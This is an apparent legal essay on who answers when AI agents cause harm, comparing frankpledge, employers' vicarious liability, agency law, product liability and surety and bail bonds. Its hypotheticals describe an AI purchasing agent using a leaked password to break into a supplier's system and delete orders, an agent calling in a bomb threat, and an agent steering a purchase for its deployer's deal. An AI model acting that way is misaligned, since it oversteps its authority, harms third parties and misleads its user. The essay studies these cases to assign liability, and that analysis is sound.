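# Sponsorship and Vouching: Who Answers When AI Agents Cause Harm

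## What it means to answer for someone else's conduct

A sponsor is a party that must answer in some way for what someone else does. An employer who pays for a driver's crash is a sponsor, and so is a parent who guarantees a student's rent. The sponsored party is the person, firm or software whose conduct the sponsor answers for, and the victim is whoever suffers the harm. Such arrangements are very old, and people have mostly set them up because whoever does the damage may have no money, may have run away, or may be a stranger whose promises people have little reason to trust. The subject has become topical again because companies now hand work to AI agents, software that sends messages, places orders and makes payments with little step-by-step human direction. Software has no money and nobody can usefully fine it, so when it does damage, either some person or company answers for it or the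 victim bears the loss.

Answering for someone else's conduct is different from paying for one's own carelessness, though both often come up in the same lawsuit. Suppose a delivery company hires a driver without checking his licence, and he runs someone over. The company pays for its own mistake. Now suppose it checked everything and trained him well, but he runs someone over because he was looking at his phone. The company did nothing wrong, but in England or the United States it will usually still have to pay. It is answering for someone else only in the second case. American lawyers call the first kind of liability direct and the second vicarious. Open Casebook, a collection of free law-school materials, takes this distinction from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law. Victims have reason to sue the company because the worker rarely has much money.

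Under negligence, a person pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes these as different duties: someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure anyone at all, while a motorist has a duty not to injure anyone carelessly. Vicarious liability combines the two. It is strict for the employer, whose own care is no defence, but the employee must first have committed a wrong, and for a road accident that normally requires proof that the driver was careless.

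### Four forms of sponsorship

Vicarious liability arises from a relationship, whether or not the sponsor promised anything. The UK Supreme Court applied two tests in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses (Appellant) v BXB (Respondent)* (2023), a case about whether a religious organisation had to answer for a crime by one of its elders. The relationship must be employment or something akin to it, and the wrong must be closely enough connected with the work. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains that people who act for others always remain liable for their own torts (civil wrongs), whether or not anyone else is liable too. Vicarious liability therefore gives the victim a second party to sue in addition to the person who committed the wrong.

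In a guarantee, the guarantor, or surety, promises to pay or perform if someone else does not. Under the *Statute of Frauds*, an English act of 1677 whose section on guarantees is still in force, nobody can sue on a promise to answer for the "debt default or miscarriages of another person" unless there is a signed written record of it. "Miscarriages" covers more than unpaid bills. Browne, in *A Treatise On The Construction Of The Statute Of Frauds*, describes *Kirkham v. Marter*, in which a man had ridden someone else's horse without permission and caused its death, and the defendant had promised the owner to cover the damage. The judges held that this was a promise to answer for another's miscarriage. Browne adds that the other person must have a legally enforceable liability of their own, a condition that matters a good deal for software. Without that liability there is nothing to guarantee,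 and the promise is the promisor's own debt.

Sponsorship can also be a condition of permission, where an authority approves a person only if a sponsor comes forward. *The Annals of Roger de Hoveden*, a twelfth-century English chronicle, records an early version. A king could pardon a man who deserved death, but the man then had to find sureties that he would keep the peace, and if he found none he was banished. A modern security clearance is similar in that an applicant needs an organisation to put them forward. The sponsor may risk money or their own standing with the authority.

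Vouching is the loosest of the four. One person recommends another for trust or access and puts their own standing, or sometimes their money, at stake. A professor who recommends a dishonest student will probably never have to pay anyone for it, but readers will give the professor's next letter less weight. The threat of losing standing therefore depends on the professor having more letters to write and on readers remembering the bad one.

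Real arrangements often combine these forms. A bail surety, for instance, gives a guarantee, and the court makes that guarantee a condition of the defendant's release.

### Frankpledge

Medieval England applied sponsorship to a large part of its male population through a system called frankpledge. Pollock and Maitland set out its rules in *The Vill and the Township*, as the thirteenth-century legal writer Bracton gave them. Every male from the age of twelve, free or serf, had to belong to a tithing. In much of the country, this was a group of ten or twelve men, sometimes more, led by a chief pledge. Magnates, knights and clerks were exempt. Freeholders were also exempt, on the theory that a man's land was as good a security as a group of neighbours. Servants and retainers needed no tithing because the head of the household answered for their appearance in court.

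The tithing's main duty was to produce any member accused of a crime. If it failed, the king's justices fined it. If the missing man belonged to no tithing, they fined his township for letting him live there outside one. Twice a year the sheriff held a court to check that everyone who ought to be in a tithing was in one, but usually only the chief pledges came, often bringing money in place of their men. In many places the local lord took over these inspections and kept the profits.

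Hoveden describes a version that gave the group more duties and more liability. When one of the ten fled, the other nine had thirty-one days to find him. If they could not, the head of the group picked two of its best men and brought in the head and two of the best men from each of the three nearest groups. With these eleven, he tried to clear his group by oath of any part in the offence or the escape. If he could not, the group made good the loss, first from the fugitive's property and then from its members' own. The same text has a separate rule for murder. If nobody could find the killer within a month and a day, the village paid 46 marks, and the wider district covered any shortfall. The king's treasurer held the money under seal for a year and a day, and the payers got it back if they caught the killer in that time.

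It is hard to say how far practice matched this, but a roll of 1221 in *Judicial Records (1220-83)* does show the fines. Agnes, the widow of Robert Wood, accused one man of killing her husband and five others of being accessories. The first man was hanged. The other five fled, among them the reeve (the local overseer) of the township of Spernal. The justices held Spernal liable to a fine because it had not arrested the five while they were living there, and again because they were in its frankpledge. Nothing in the entry suggests that Agnes received any of the money. On this evidence, frankpledge looks more like a fine for losing a suspect than a way of compensating victims. A court's own record is probably a better guide to practice than a chronicler's copy of old laws, but the rolls are biased too, because they record the men who got away and cannot show how often fear of a fine led neighbours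 to restrain someone.

The frankpledge system never covered the whole country. Jurors in Westmorland declared that it had never existed north of the Trent, which was probably an exaggeration. By the fifteenth century it was dying out, according to Cannon in *frankpledge*.

### Five questions for comparing sponsors

A medieval tithing, an employer and a bail surety look very different, but we can compare them by asking the same five questions about each. We start with frankpledge, the system of tithings.

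1. What ties the sponsor to the sponsored party? In frankpledge it was residence and status. The members were mostly unfree men, and Pollock and Maitland think that the lord or his steward put them into tithings and that they could not resist.
2. Which acts count? A crime by itself cost the tithing nothing if it handed the man over. It paid when he escaped.
3. What can the sponsor lose? On the thirteenth-century rolls, a fine. In Hoveden's account, whatever part of the loss the fugitive's own goods did not cover.
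4. What control does the sponsor have? Neighbours could watch one another, and the chief pledge had some authority over his men. Getting rid of a troublemaker was harder. There are records of a chief pledge paying his lord a few pence to have a man taken out of his tithing, presumably a man he expected to cost him more.
5. Does the sponsor have recourse, meaning a right to recover what it paid from the party that caused the loss? Hoveden's rule came close to this by using up the fugitive's property first. With the Spernal fugitives it would not have been worth much. One of them, Henry, had no goods at all, and the reeve's came to 14 shillings, for which the sheriff had to account.

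A sponsor with a lot to lose has a reason to use whatever control it has over the party it sponsors. If it has no control, it can only pay for the harm or refuse to sponsor anyone, and some sponsors, such as the men in a tithing, could not refuse. Recourse moves the loss back to the party that caused it, but only if that party has assets.

### AI agents and legal agents

The word "agent" means different things in computing and in law. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) notes that even researchers on AI agents don't agree on a single use of it. The paper defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that pursues an objective by changing its environment. The software repeatedly takes in information, acts, and takes in the result. An AI agent books a trip itself, while a language model that only writes an itinerary leaves a human to decide whether to book anything.

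In law, an agent is a person who agrees with another person, the principal, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can be liable for exceeding the authority the principal gave. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who spends $150 on an overnight delivery when the principal allowed up to $100. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent owes it to the principal. Software can't consent to such a relationship and has no money of its own to repay the principal. It can still overspend, and one incident they cite is a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. The two kinds of agent are similar enough that legal rules about authority may be a useful guide, but an AI agent is not a legal agent, and a company does not become a principal in the legal sense just by using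 one.

Up to three parties stand behind an AI agent: the developer, which makes the model; the deployer, which puts the agent to work; and the user, who gives it a task. One company sometimes fills more than one of these roles, but when the parties are separate, their interests can diverge. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

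### The wholesaler's purchasing agent

Suppose a wholesaler deploys a purchasing agent built on another company's model, and an employee gives it ordinary buying work. The agent finds a leaked password, uses it to enter a supplier's system, and deletes the supplier's orders. The supplier loses $10 million, although nobody at the wholesaler told the agent to use the password or delete the orders.

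The model company is the developer here, the wholesaler is the deployer, its employee is the user, and the supplier is the victim. If the wholesaler was careless, for example by ignoring earlier warnings that the agent was trying passwords, the supplier can claim for the wholesaler's own negligence and does not need a theory of sponsorship. The case is harder if the wholesaler took every reasonable precaution. The supplier can then recover from the wholesaler only if the wholesaler must answer for the agent's conduct without being at fault itself, and the older forms of liability for another do not quite fit. Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by someone who could be sued for it, and nobody can sue the agent. For much the same reason, a surety could guarantee the wholesaler's debts but not the agent's, because the agent cannot owe any.

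The answers to the five questions are also less comfortable than they were for a tithing. The tie is the wholesaler's voluntary decision to deploy the agent. The acts are ones nobody requested, committed while the agent was doing an assigned job. The stake could be the full $10 million or nothing, depending on the law. Control is divided, since the wholesaler chose what the agent could reach and the developer shaped how the model behaves. The wholesaler has no recourse against the agent, but it might recover something from the developer if their contract allows it.

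## Employers' liability for employees' wrongs, and whether it reaches AI agents

Employers have been liable for their employees' wrongs for centuries, though judges have never quite agreed why. Lord Pearce, an English judge, wrote in 1965 that the doctrine came from "social convenience and rough justice". *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2023) considers that description still apt. The rules are clearer. The victim has to show a tort by the employee, a relationship of employment or something close to it, and a close enough link between the tort and the job.

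### What the victim has to show

An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was a tort. If a child runs out in front of a delivery driver who is going slowly and watching the road, the employer owes nothing, even though its van injured the child.

An ordinary job with a contract and a wage easily satisfies the relationship test. In the 2023 BXB case, the UK Supreme Court decided that the wrongdoer's position as an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation was akin to employment. According to the court's summary, he did work the organisation assigned to him, his duties were integral to its aims, it had procedures for appointing and removing elders, and elders had a place in its hierarchy.

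The claim failed because the wrong was not closely enough connected with the elder's role. The elder and his wife were close friends of a couple in the congregation, Mr and Mrs B. One day in 1990, the four of them went evangelising from door to door and later returned to the elder's house. He raped Mrs B in a back room, where she had gone to persuade him to talk to the other elders about his depression. The trial judge awarded her £62,000 and the Court of Appeal upheld the award, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. The wrong had to be "so closely connected with acts that the tortfeasor was authorised to do" that it could fairly be regarded as done in the course of the job. The elder was not doing an elder's work at the time, and he was abusing his position as a friend. The judges accepted that Mrs B would have ended the friendship if he had not been an elder, and so the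 attack would not have happened but for his position, but they held that this was not enough. They also refused to treat the organisation's greater ability to pay as a reason to make it liable. The same test applies to sexual abuse as to every other kind of wrong, a point that the case note *A Grand Unified Theory for the "Close Connection Test"* stresses.

American courts ask whether the employee acted within the "scope of employment". Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, quotes the conditions in an older Restatement. The employee must be doing the kind of work they were hired to do, more or less within working hours and the usual area, and at least partly to serve the employer. If the employee uses force on someone, the employer must have been able to expect it.

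When these conditions hold, the employer and employee are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from either, but not twice. An employer that pays is normally entitled to recover the money from the employee, but few seem to try. Sykes cites limited evidence for this and suggests likely reasons: the lawsuit costs money, the employee often has little, and bankrupting a worker hurts the morale of the others.

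### Careless employers and independent contractors

Direct liability, for the employer's own carelessness, takes two main forms, which Gabison and Xian (2025) call negligent hiring and negligent supervision in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Sykes gives the example of a landlord who hires a convicted rapist as a security guard and gives him a pass key to the tenants' apartments. In one real case, New York City kept a policeman on the force although it knew he was prone to drunkenness, and he later shot two people while drunk on duty. Such a claim can cover conduct outside the job because the fault is the employer's own, but an employer that vetted and supervised the employee properly has a defence.

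Gabison and Xian apply claims of negligent selection and supervision to AI without much difficulty. A company that gives a task to an unsuitable AI agent may have been negligent in choosing it. If that agent then hands parts of the task to other agents, they think negligent supervision is the better claim against the company.

Someone who hires an independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's torts. A contractor differs from an employee mainly in how much control the hirer has over the way the work is done. A homeowner tells a plumber which pipe to fix but not how to hold the wrench, while a factory can give its own maintenance staff detailed orders. The homeowner can still be liable for carelessly choosing the plumber. Some duties are also non-delegable, meaning that a party can pay someone else to perform them but remains liable if the work goes wrong. Very dangerous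 work, such as blasting, is a common example. The line between employee and contractor also matters for companies that rent an AI agent from someone else.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who relied on appearances. Suppose a company tells a salesman to stop taking deposits but leaves him at his desk with his business cards. If he then takes a customer's deposit and keeps it, the company may have to make good the loss, because its own conduct led the customer to trust him. The doctrine suits AI agents quite well because it depends on what the company led the outsider to believe and hardly at all on what the agent is. Technology's Legal Edge's *You're Only Liable Twice*, a law-firm blog post on English law, notes that companies can find apparent authority hard to disprove. Apparent authority helps customers and trading partners more than strangers. For example, the supplier whose orders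 the wholesaler's purchasing agent deleted did not rely on anything the agent told it.

### Why liability stops at the edge of the job

Sykes asks what society gains or loses by moving the boundary. He starts by supposing that employees can always pay damages in full and that agreements cost nothing to make. The boundary would then not matter, because the employer and employee would settle between themselves who bears the loss, whichever of them the victim sued.

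In reality, many employees cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose an employee who owns $10,000 has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. If the employer promises to cover him, the promise costs it $100,000 on average. The employee gains only protection for his $10,000, so he will not accept a pay cut anywhere near large enough to offset the employer's cost. Both do better by leaving the liability with him, and the victim goes mostly unpaid. The business then looks more profitable than it is and tends to grow too large. Vicarious liability makes the business bear the cost of the harm.

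This only makes sense for costs that the business causes, which Sykes tests by supposing that the business closes and the employee stays unemployed. The business fully caused the wrong if the chance of it would fall to zero, and partly caused it if the chance would fall but not to zero. He gives the example of someone who has a 10 percent chance of doing $10,000 of harm while unemployed and a 20 percent chance while working at either of two department stores. Each store adds (0.2 − 0.1) × $10,000 = $1,000 to the expected harm. Comparing the stores with each other would wrongly put the added harm at zero, and both would hire too many people. Ideally a business that partly caused a wrong would pay for part of it, but Sykes concedes that courts may be unable to work out the share.

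In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, the court held the government liable after a drunken Coast Guard sailor vandalized a drydock. Judge Friendly reasoned that drunkenness ashore was a well-known part of a sailor's life, so the damage arose from the nature of the work. He added that the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he was drinking, because anyone in the community might create that risk.

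Sykes would not hold an employer liable when an employee crashes while shopping for groceries on a weekend. The employee would buy groceries with or without the job, and the employer can do very little about how he drives on a Saturday. Making the employer pay would raise its costs and prices without preventing many crashes. The law doesn't hold the employer liable here either. Sykes is less satisfied with how courts treat intermediate cases, where an employee on a business trip turns off the route for an errand. Courts have often measured the length of the detour, which Sykes thinks is mostly irrelevant. A long sightseeing detour in a distant city may happen only because of the job, while a short stop at a shop on the way home may be an errand the employee would have run anyway.

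This account is in some tension with BXB. Sykes approves of an American decision that let a jury hold a trucking company liable for a rape by one of its deliverymen, assuming that the job made the crime considerably more likely by getting him through the victim's door. In BXB, the UK Supreme Court required more than a causal contribution from the elder's role. Sykes would probably ask how much being an elder raised the risk of such an attack, but the English test does not depend on that.

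Sykes's test is easy to apply to software. If the wholesaler had never switched on its purchasing agent, the chance of that agent breaking into a supplier's system would have been zero, so under the test the business fully caused the break-in. But Sykes defines a wrong as an injurious act that leads to liability, so his test assumes that somebody has already committed a wrong and helps decide who should pay for it.

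### Can software take the employee's place?

Writers have not agreed on what an AI agent is. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles and found two main approaches, one treating the AI agent as a tool or system that pursues goals and the other treating it as the agent of a principal. The second approach has to account for the fact that software cannot consent to be a legal agent, cannot commit a tort, and takes actions that nobody specified in advance.

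Consent is the most obvious problem, though probably the least important. Under a 2006 comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. At present, according to the comment, programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as a fault in any other instrument. Lior (2020) argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that courts should treat AI systems as servants of the people who control them. She emphasizes the words "at present" and points out that courts sometimes infer an agency relationship from the circumstances, without any formal agreement.

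She could have gone further, because an injured stranger's claim rarely depends much on whether the agent consented. Sykes describes the "family purpose doctrine" in some American states, which treats a child who drives the family car for a family purpose as the agent of the parent who owns it. It would be odd to make the parent's liability depend on whether the child had agreed to owe fiduciary duties. Consent matters more between the agent and the principal, where it helps explain why the agent owes loyalty and obedience.

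Technology's Legal Edge suggests that English courts might extend "akin to employment" to cover AI agents, which would make the deployer vicariously liable. Most of the features listed in BXB fit reasonably well. A company assigns the agent work that may be central to its business, and it can install and remove the agent. But the elder in BXB was a person who had committed a tort, and the blog post leaves open whether an AI agent has enough legal personality to owe anyone a duty of care.

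The harder problem is that negligence is a breach of a duty, and software has no duties. Many other torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and software arguably intends nothing. The family purpose doctrine doesn't solve this, because it still requires the teenager to have driven carelessly.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way around this. They note that the law already judges people by external standards. A driver must meet the standard of a reasonable driver whatever he was thinking, and courts read a contract as a reasonable person would have understood it. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold the people who design and use it to objective standards of conduct. They argue that a company should not be able to lower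 its duty of care by replacing a person with software.

Objective standards can be criticized as harsh, and the law sometimes has good reason to consider a person's state of mind. In American defamation law, a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. Ayres and Balkin answer that this requirement protects human liberty, and that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened. This seems right about the program, but it is a less complete answer for the company behind it, which may well stop offering a useful service if the standard is too strict. Ayres and Balkin do say that the rules should not chill useful innovation.

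Making the software a legal person would also give the victim a wrongdoer to sue, but the software could not pay unless someone gave it money. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think that attributing an AI agent's conduct to others through agency law achieves in practice what personhood proposals are meant to achieve. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), also rejects personhood as a solution, but she raises a difficulty for attribution. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position.

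### The edge of an AI agent's job

Much of the law on scope of employment concerns what employees do when they are not quite at work. Lior argues that an AI system has no private life and serves its principal the whole time it is switched on. She was writing about systems built for one purpose, whereas companies can now have a general-purpose agent handle customer complaints in the morning and stock orders in the afternoon. Her point still holds for such an agent, because it has no personal errands to run between tasks.

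Some of what an agent does may fall outside the scope of its job. Riedl and Desai repeat a hypothetical from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which someone asks an agent how to get out of a boring class and it calls in a bomb threat. The user wanted to get out of the class, but hardly any user would have approved of the method. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law fills gaps in a human agent's instructions through implied authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably understood the instructions to allow. For software, a court would have to ask what a reasonable person would have understood, and no reasonable person would think the instructions covered a bomb threat. If scope depended on implied authority, the most alarming things AI agents do would fall outside it, and the deployer would escape liability in the cases where victims most need compensation.

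Employers' liability is broader than that. A leading American textbook, which Sykes quotes, includes acts that are ways of carrying out the job's objectives, "even though quite improper ones". Lior makes a similar point. She thinks the danger with AI agents is excessive loyalty, because they may take extreme measures to finish a task, and an employer can be liable for deliberate wrongs that an employee commits to serve it. On this approach, the court would look more at the task the agent was pursuing and less at whether anyone would have approved of the means, so the bomb threat would be within scope. Given the doctrine's logic, I think this is more workable than guessing at what software understood, but it still leaves hard cases in which the record shows no connection between the agent's action and any task it had.

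### Who would the employer be?

Treating an AI agent as a servant requires deciding whose servant it is. Lior considers two candidates, whoever sent the agent on the particular task and whoever had the most ability to supervise and direct it. She prefers the second because that party can decide whether to spend more on safety or pay for the harm. In her example, a security robot runs over an infant in a shopping mall's parking lot. If the mall owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it, the mall is the principal. If the designer knew of the fault and failed to update the software, the designer is also a principal, and each is liable to the victim for the whole loss.

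Lior does not want legislators to name the responsible party in advance, because control varies so much from case to case. But companies would then often find out only after an accident which of them the court regarded as the principal, and until then they would not know how much insurance to buy. Joint liability protects the victim from this uncertainty but not the companies.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, disputes the comparison between AI agents and legal agents. A legal agent owes undivided loyalty to the principal. The paper argues that an AI agent cannot be loyal to the user alone, because it follows rules from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product, and the user, and the developer's instructions can override the user's for safety reasons. Removing the other parties'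 rules, it argues, would create an "AI henchman" that carries out illegal orders. It also argues that the software cannot be a subagent of the company providing it, since a subagent has to be personally liable and put the principal's interests ahead of the provider's. The paper concludes that the provider should be the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

This is a strong objection to telling users that they have a loyal agent, but it has less force against making somebody pay an injured stranger. The duty of loyalty protects the principal, and employers are routinely held liable for wrongs committed by disloyal employees. If a driver who secretly takes bribes from a rival firm injures a pedestrian while making his employer's deliveries, the employer can still be liable. American agency law also allows two principals to appoint the same agent, as Lior points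 out. The objection does show that control over an AI agent is divided, and if liability depends on control, a court may have good reason to look beyond the deployer.

### Treating the agent as a tool

The comment in the *Restatement* offers a simpler approach. It treats the AI agent as the deployer's tool instead of a servant, so nobody needs to ask whether the agent agreed to anything. A builder whose crane drops a beam is liable if he maintained or used the crane carelessly. If the crane had a hidden defect, the victim can sue the manufacturer.

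Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is sympathetic to this way of thinking. He argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs adjustments rather than an overhaul. Courts have long dealt with opaque causes, for example when deciding in medical malpractice cases whether a treatment made a difference to a patient who might not have recovered anyway. He also proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, a classification that could decide a case. Gabison and Xian explain that manufacturers are usually strictly liable for defective products, while courts judging a design often look at whether a better alternative existed, which is closer to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

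Lior objects to the product comparison mainly because AI systems behave unpredictably in ways that a refrigerator does not. Herbosch agrees that they are unpredictable but doubts that this is enough to require new law. Both positions are reasonable, and they overlap in practice because Lior would let victims use product liability whenever they can prove a defect. The approaches differ when the deployer was careful and the victim cannot prove a defect, since Lior's would let the victim recover from the principal and the tool approach would leave the victim with nothing.

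### The wholesaler's case under each view

Suppose first that the wholesaler had employed a human buyer, who found the leaked password, got into the supplier's system and deleted its orders. He is an employee and has very likely committed a tort. Whether the tort is sufficiently connected with his job depends on his reasons. If he was trying to move his employer's purchase up the queue, he was doing his job by a grossly improper method, and an American court might well make the wholesaler pay the $10 million. If he had a personal grudge against the supplier, the wholesaler would probably not be liable under the traditional American rule. In England, the supplier would have to show that the break-in was closely connected with the buying he was authorised to do, and the outcome is hard to predict.

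If the software did the buyer's job instead and the law treated it as only a tool, a wholesaler that took every reasonable precaution would pay nothing. The supplier could sue the developer, but it would have to prove a defect, and courts are often unwilling to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases. Herbosch's proposal about training data would help the supplier if the developer had trained the model badly on what to do with passwords it came across. Otherwise the supplier may bear the whole loss, and the wholesaler will have avoided a possible $10 million liability by automating the buyer's job.

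Ayres and Balkin want to prevent that kind of escape, but it is not entirely clear that their proposal does. Under their presumption about intention, a court can treat the deletion as deliberate. If the wholesaler must then answer for the agent as it would for a human buyer, it pays despite its care. But elsewhere they describe the duty as reasonable care in designing, training and supervising the program, and their worked example, on false statements by chatbots, uses a negligence standard. Under that standard, the careful wholesaler pays nothing, just as it would if the agent were a tool.

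Lior's approach gives the supplier the best chance. The wholesaler chose the agent's tasks and what it could reach, so the wholesaler is probably a principal and strictly liable for the $10 million. If the developer knew that the model tended to try passwords and did nothing, the supplier could collect the full sum from either company. But strict liability for an agent's conduct still needs a standard for telling wrongful conduct from conduct that merely costs someone money. Suppose the agent had instead cost the supplier $10 million by lawfully cancelling a large contract. The wholesaler shouldn't have to pay for that, because a human buyer who did the same would have committed no wrong. Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, the court could ask whether the act would have been a tort if an employee had done it.

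If *Agents Aren't Agents* is right that the provider is the legal agent, liability depends on who runs the software. A wholesaler that built and runs its own purchasing agent on a licensed model is arguably its own provider, and so would be liable. If the wholesaler instead rents a finished purchasing service, the service company closely resembles an independent contractor. The service company would be liable, but the wholesaler normally would not be, unless it chose the service carelessly or had a duty that it could not delegate.

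The answer on consent doesn't change any of these results. The most important question is whether a court will treat the software's act as a wrong without requiring a human wrongdoer, because otherwise a careful wholesaler isn't liable. For the supplier to succeed, the deletion must also fall within the agent's job. Even under strict liability, a court might reduce the award if the supplier knew about the leaked password and failed to change it.

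The result could also change if an outsider had taken control of the agent. Lior would then usually hold the designer or manufacturer liable, because owners can do little to prevent hacking. That reason probably doesn't apply to the wholesaler, which decided what systems the agent could enter and could have restricted its access beforehand.

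## Guarantees and surety bonds

Unlike an employer, a surety is liable only because it made a promise. In a surety bond, it normally charges a fee for that promise and limits its liability to a fixed sum. The other two parties are the bonded party, which owes work or money, and the beneficiary, to whom it is owed.

As with any guarantee, the surety's duty is secondary, so it normally owes nothing if the bonded party owes nothing. The bond caps what the surety must pay at an amount called the penal sum, and the beneficiary bears any loss above it unless the bonded party can pay. The bonded party pays a premium for the bond and agrees to repay whatever the surety pays out. A surety with doubts about the bonded party may also ask for collateral, which is assets it can keep or sell if it isn't repaid.

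Surety bonds work differently from insurance, though insurance companies issue many of them. The bonded party buys the bond to protect someone else, the beneficiary, and must repay the surety for any claim it pays. A homeowner doesn't have to repay a fire insurer, which expects some fires and sets its premiums so that many policyholders together cover them. A surety is more like a bank considering a loan. It tries to pick customers who will never default, and the premium is mostly a charge for the use of its good credit.

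### A performance bond from underwriting to claim

Suppose a town wants a school built for $5 million and will only hire a builder who has a performance bond for the full price. The builder applies to a surety, which looks at the builder's accounts, past projects and other current work. The surety agrees to issue the bond for a premium of $75,000, provided the builder's two owners also promise to repay any loss with their own money. If the accounts had looked worse, the surety might have asked for collateral or refused. The builder could not have got the job without the bond, so the surety is a gatekeeper as well as a source of money.

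The builder stops work halfway through, after the town has paid $3 million. The town declares the builder in default and claims on the bond. The surety investigates first, because the builder may have a good excuse. For example, the town may have stopped paying its bills. If the claim is sound, the surety can lend the builder enough to finish, bring in another builder, or pay the town. The cheapest replacement wants $2.9 million. The town still has the $2 million it never paid out, so the surety owes the remaining $900,000, which it tries to recover from the builder and its owners. If finishing the school cost $8 million, the shortfall would be $6 million. The surety would pay $5 million, and the town would have to cover the last $1 million unless it could recover that from the builder.

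The owners have their own savings at stake, which gives them a reason to finish the school. The surety loses money only if the owners can't repay it, so it has a reason to check them carefully beforehand. If the builder's digger knocks down a neighbour's garden wall, the neighbour can't claim on the bond because they are not its beneficiary, and would have to sue the builder.

### Commercial bail

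Bail is a good test of whether a surety changes anyone's behaviour, because courts record which defendants return. The defendant is the bonded party, the court is the beneficiary, and a bail bond agent is the surety. *All profit, no risk* (Sawyer, 2022) explains that a defendant who can't afford the bail amount buys a bond, usually for a nonrefundable premium of about 10 percent, and that the agent typically also wants collateral worth the full amount. *Corporate Manipulation of Commercial Bail Regulation* (Gordon, 2021) describes the case of Ronald Egana, whose bail a Louisiana court set at $26,000. His mother and a friend couldn't afford the $3,275 premium, so the bond company let him pay in instalments if he wore an ankle monitor. After he signed, the company told him the monitor would cost another $10 a day.

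A bail agent has several ways to recover a loss. In Dallas County, co-signers can end up owing the forfeited bond, court costs and interest (Clipper, Morris and Russell-Kaplan, 2017, *The link between bond forfeiture and pretrial release mechanism*). An insurance company usually backs the agent, but Sawyer reports that agents typically pay 10 percent of each premium into a fund that the insurer can use before its own money.

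Critics, including Justice Douglas in a Supreme Court case, have long objected that the defendant has no financial reason to come back because he loses the premium either way. Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, answer that the premium was never supposed to provide the incentive. Many defendants have nothing to lose, so agents get relatives to co-sign. A defendant who doesn't fear the law may still fear his mother's reaction if she is about to lose her house. Agents also remind clients of court dates and make some of them check in. If a client disappears, the agent typically has 90 to 180 days to bring him back before the court forfeits the bond, which means it orders the agent to pay. Agents can enter a fugitive's home without a warrant and take him across state lines without extradition. They say they need 95 percent of their clients to show up just to break even.

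Helland and Tabarrok tested this on felony cases from 1988 to 1996, drawn from about 40 jurisdictions chosen to represent the 75 most populous American counties. They compared surety bonds with three other kinds of release. Release on "own recognizance" requires only a promise to return. With a deposit bond, the defendant pays the court up to 10 percent of the bail and owes the rest if he absconds. With a cash bond, he pays the court the full amount at the start. Before any adjustment, the rates were as follows.

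| Type of release | Defendants | Missed a court date | Of those, still missing after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own recognizance | 20,944 | 26% | 32% |
| Deposit bond | 3,605 | 21% | 33% |
| Cash bond | 2,482 | 20% | 40% |
| Surety bond | 9,198 | 17% | 21% |

These rates partly reflect differences between the defendants, because judges don't assign types of release at random. To account for this, Helland and Tabarrok estimated each defendant's chance of getting each type of release, using the charge, criminal record, earlier missed court dates, age, sex, county and year, and paired defendants who had nearly the same chance but had received different types. Among matched defendants, those on surety bonds were 7.3 percentage points (28 percent) less likely to miss a court date than those released on their own recognizance. They were 3.9 points less likely to miss one than defendants on deposit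 bonds, and about as likely to miss one as defendants who had paid cash.

The differences in recapture were larger. Among people who had missed a court date, the share still missing a year later was 17 percentage points lower on surety bonds than on own recognizance, 15.5 points lower than on deposit bonds and 25.6 points lower than on cash bonds. The gap was already visible within a week. A defendant who has paid cash usually turns up because he has a lot to lose, but if he runs, he has already accepted losing the money and only the police are looking for him. A surety also has a reason to look for him, because it loses money until he is found. If these estimates are right, sureties do more to bring back defendants who run than to keep them from running.

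Helland and Tabarrok's conclusion is disputed. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which collected the data, warned in its March 2010 *Data Advisory* that nobody should use them to judge whether one type of release works better than another. The data contain nothing on defendants' jobs, incomes, drug use, mental health or ties to the community. Helland and Tabarrok had tried to check for such hidden differences. They reasoned that a bond shouldn't affect whether someone is arrested for a new crime, so if surety clients were just better behaved, they would also have fewer new arrests. After matching, surety clients had no fewer new arrests than people released on their own recognizance or on deposit bonds. This is a sensible check, but a steady job or a family in town may keep someone from fleeing without keeping him from committing new crimes. Another check used people who were arrested again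 while free on their own recognizance. Of those then released on a surety bond, only 1.5 percent became fugitives in the first case, compared with 8 percent of those released again on their own recognizance. But that 1.5 percent is only two of 134 people.

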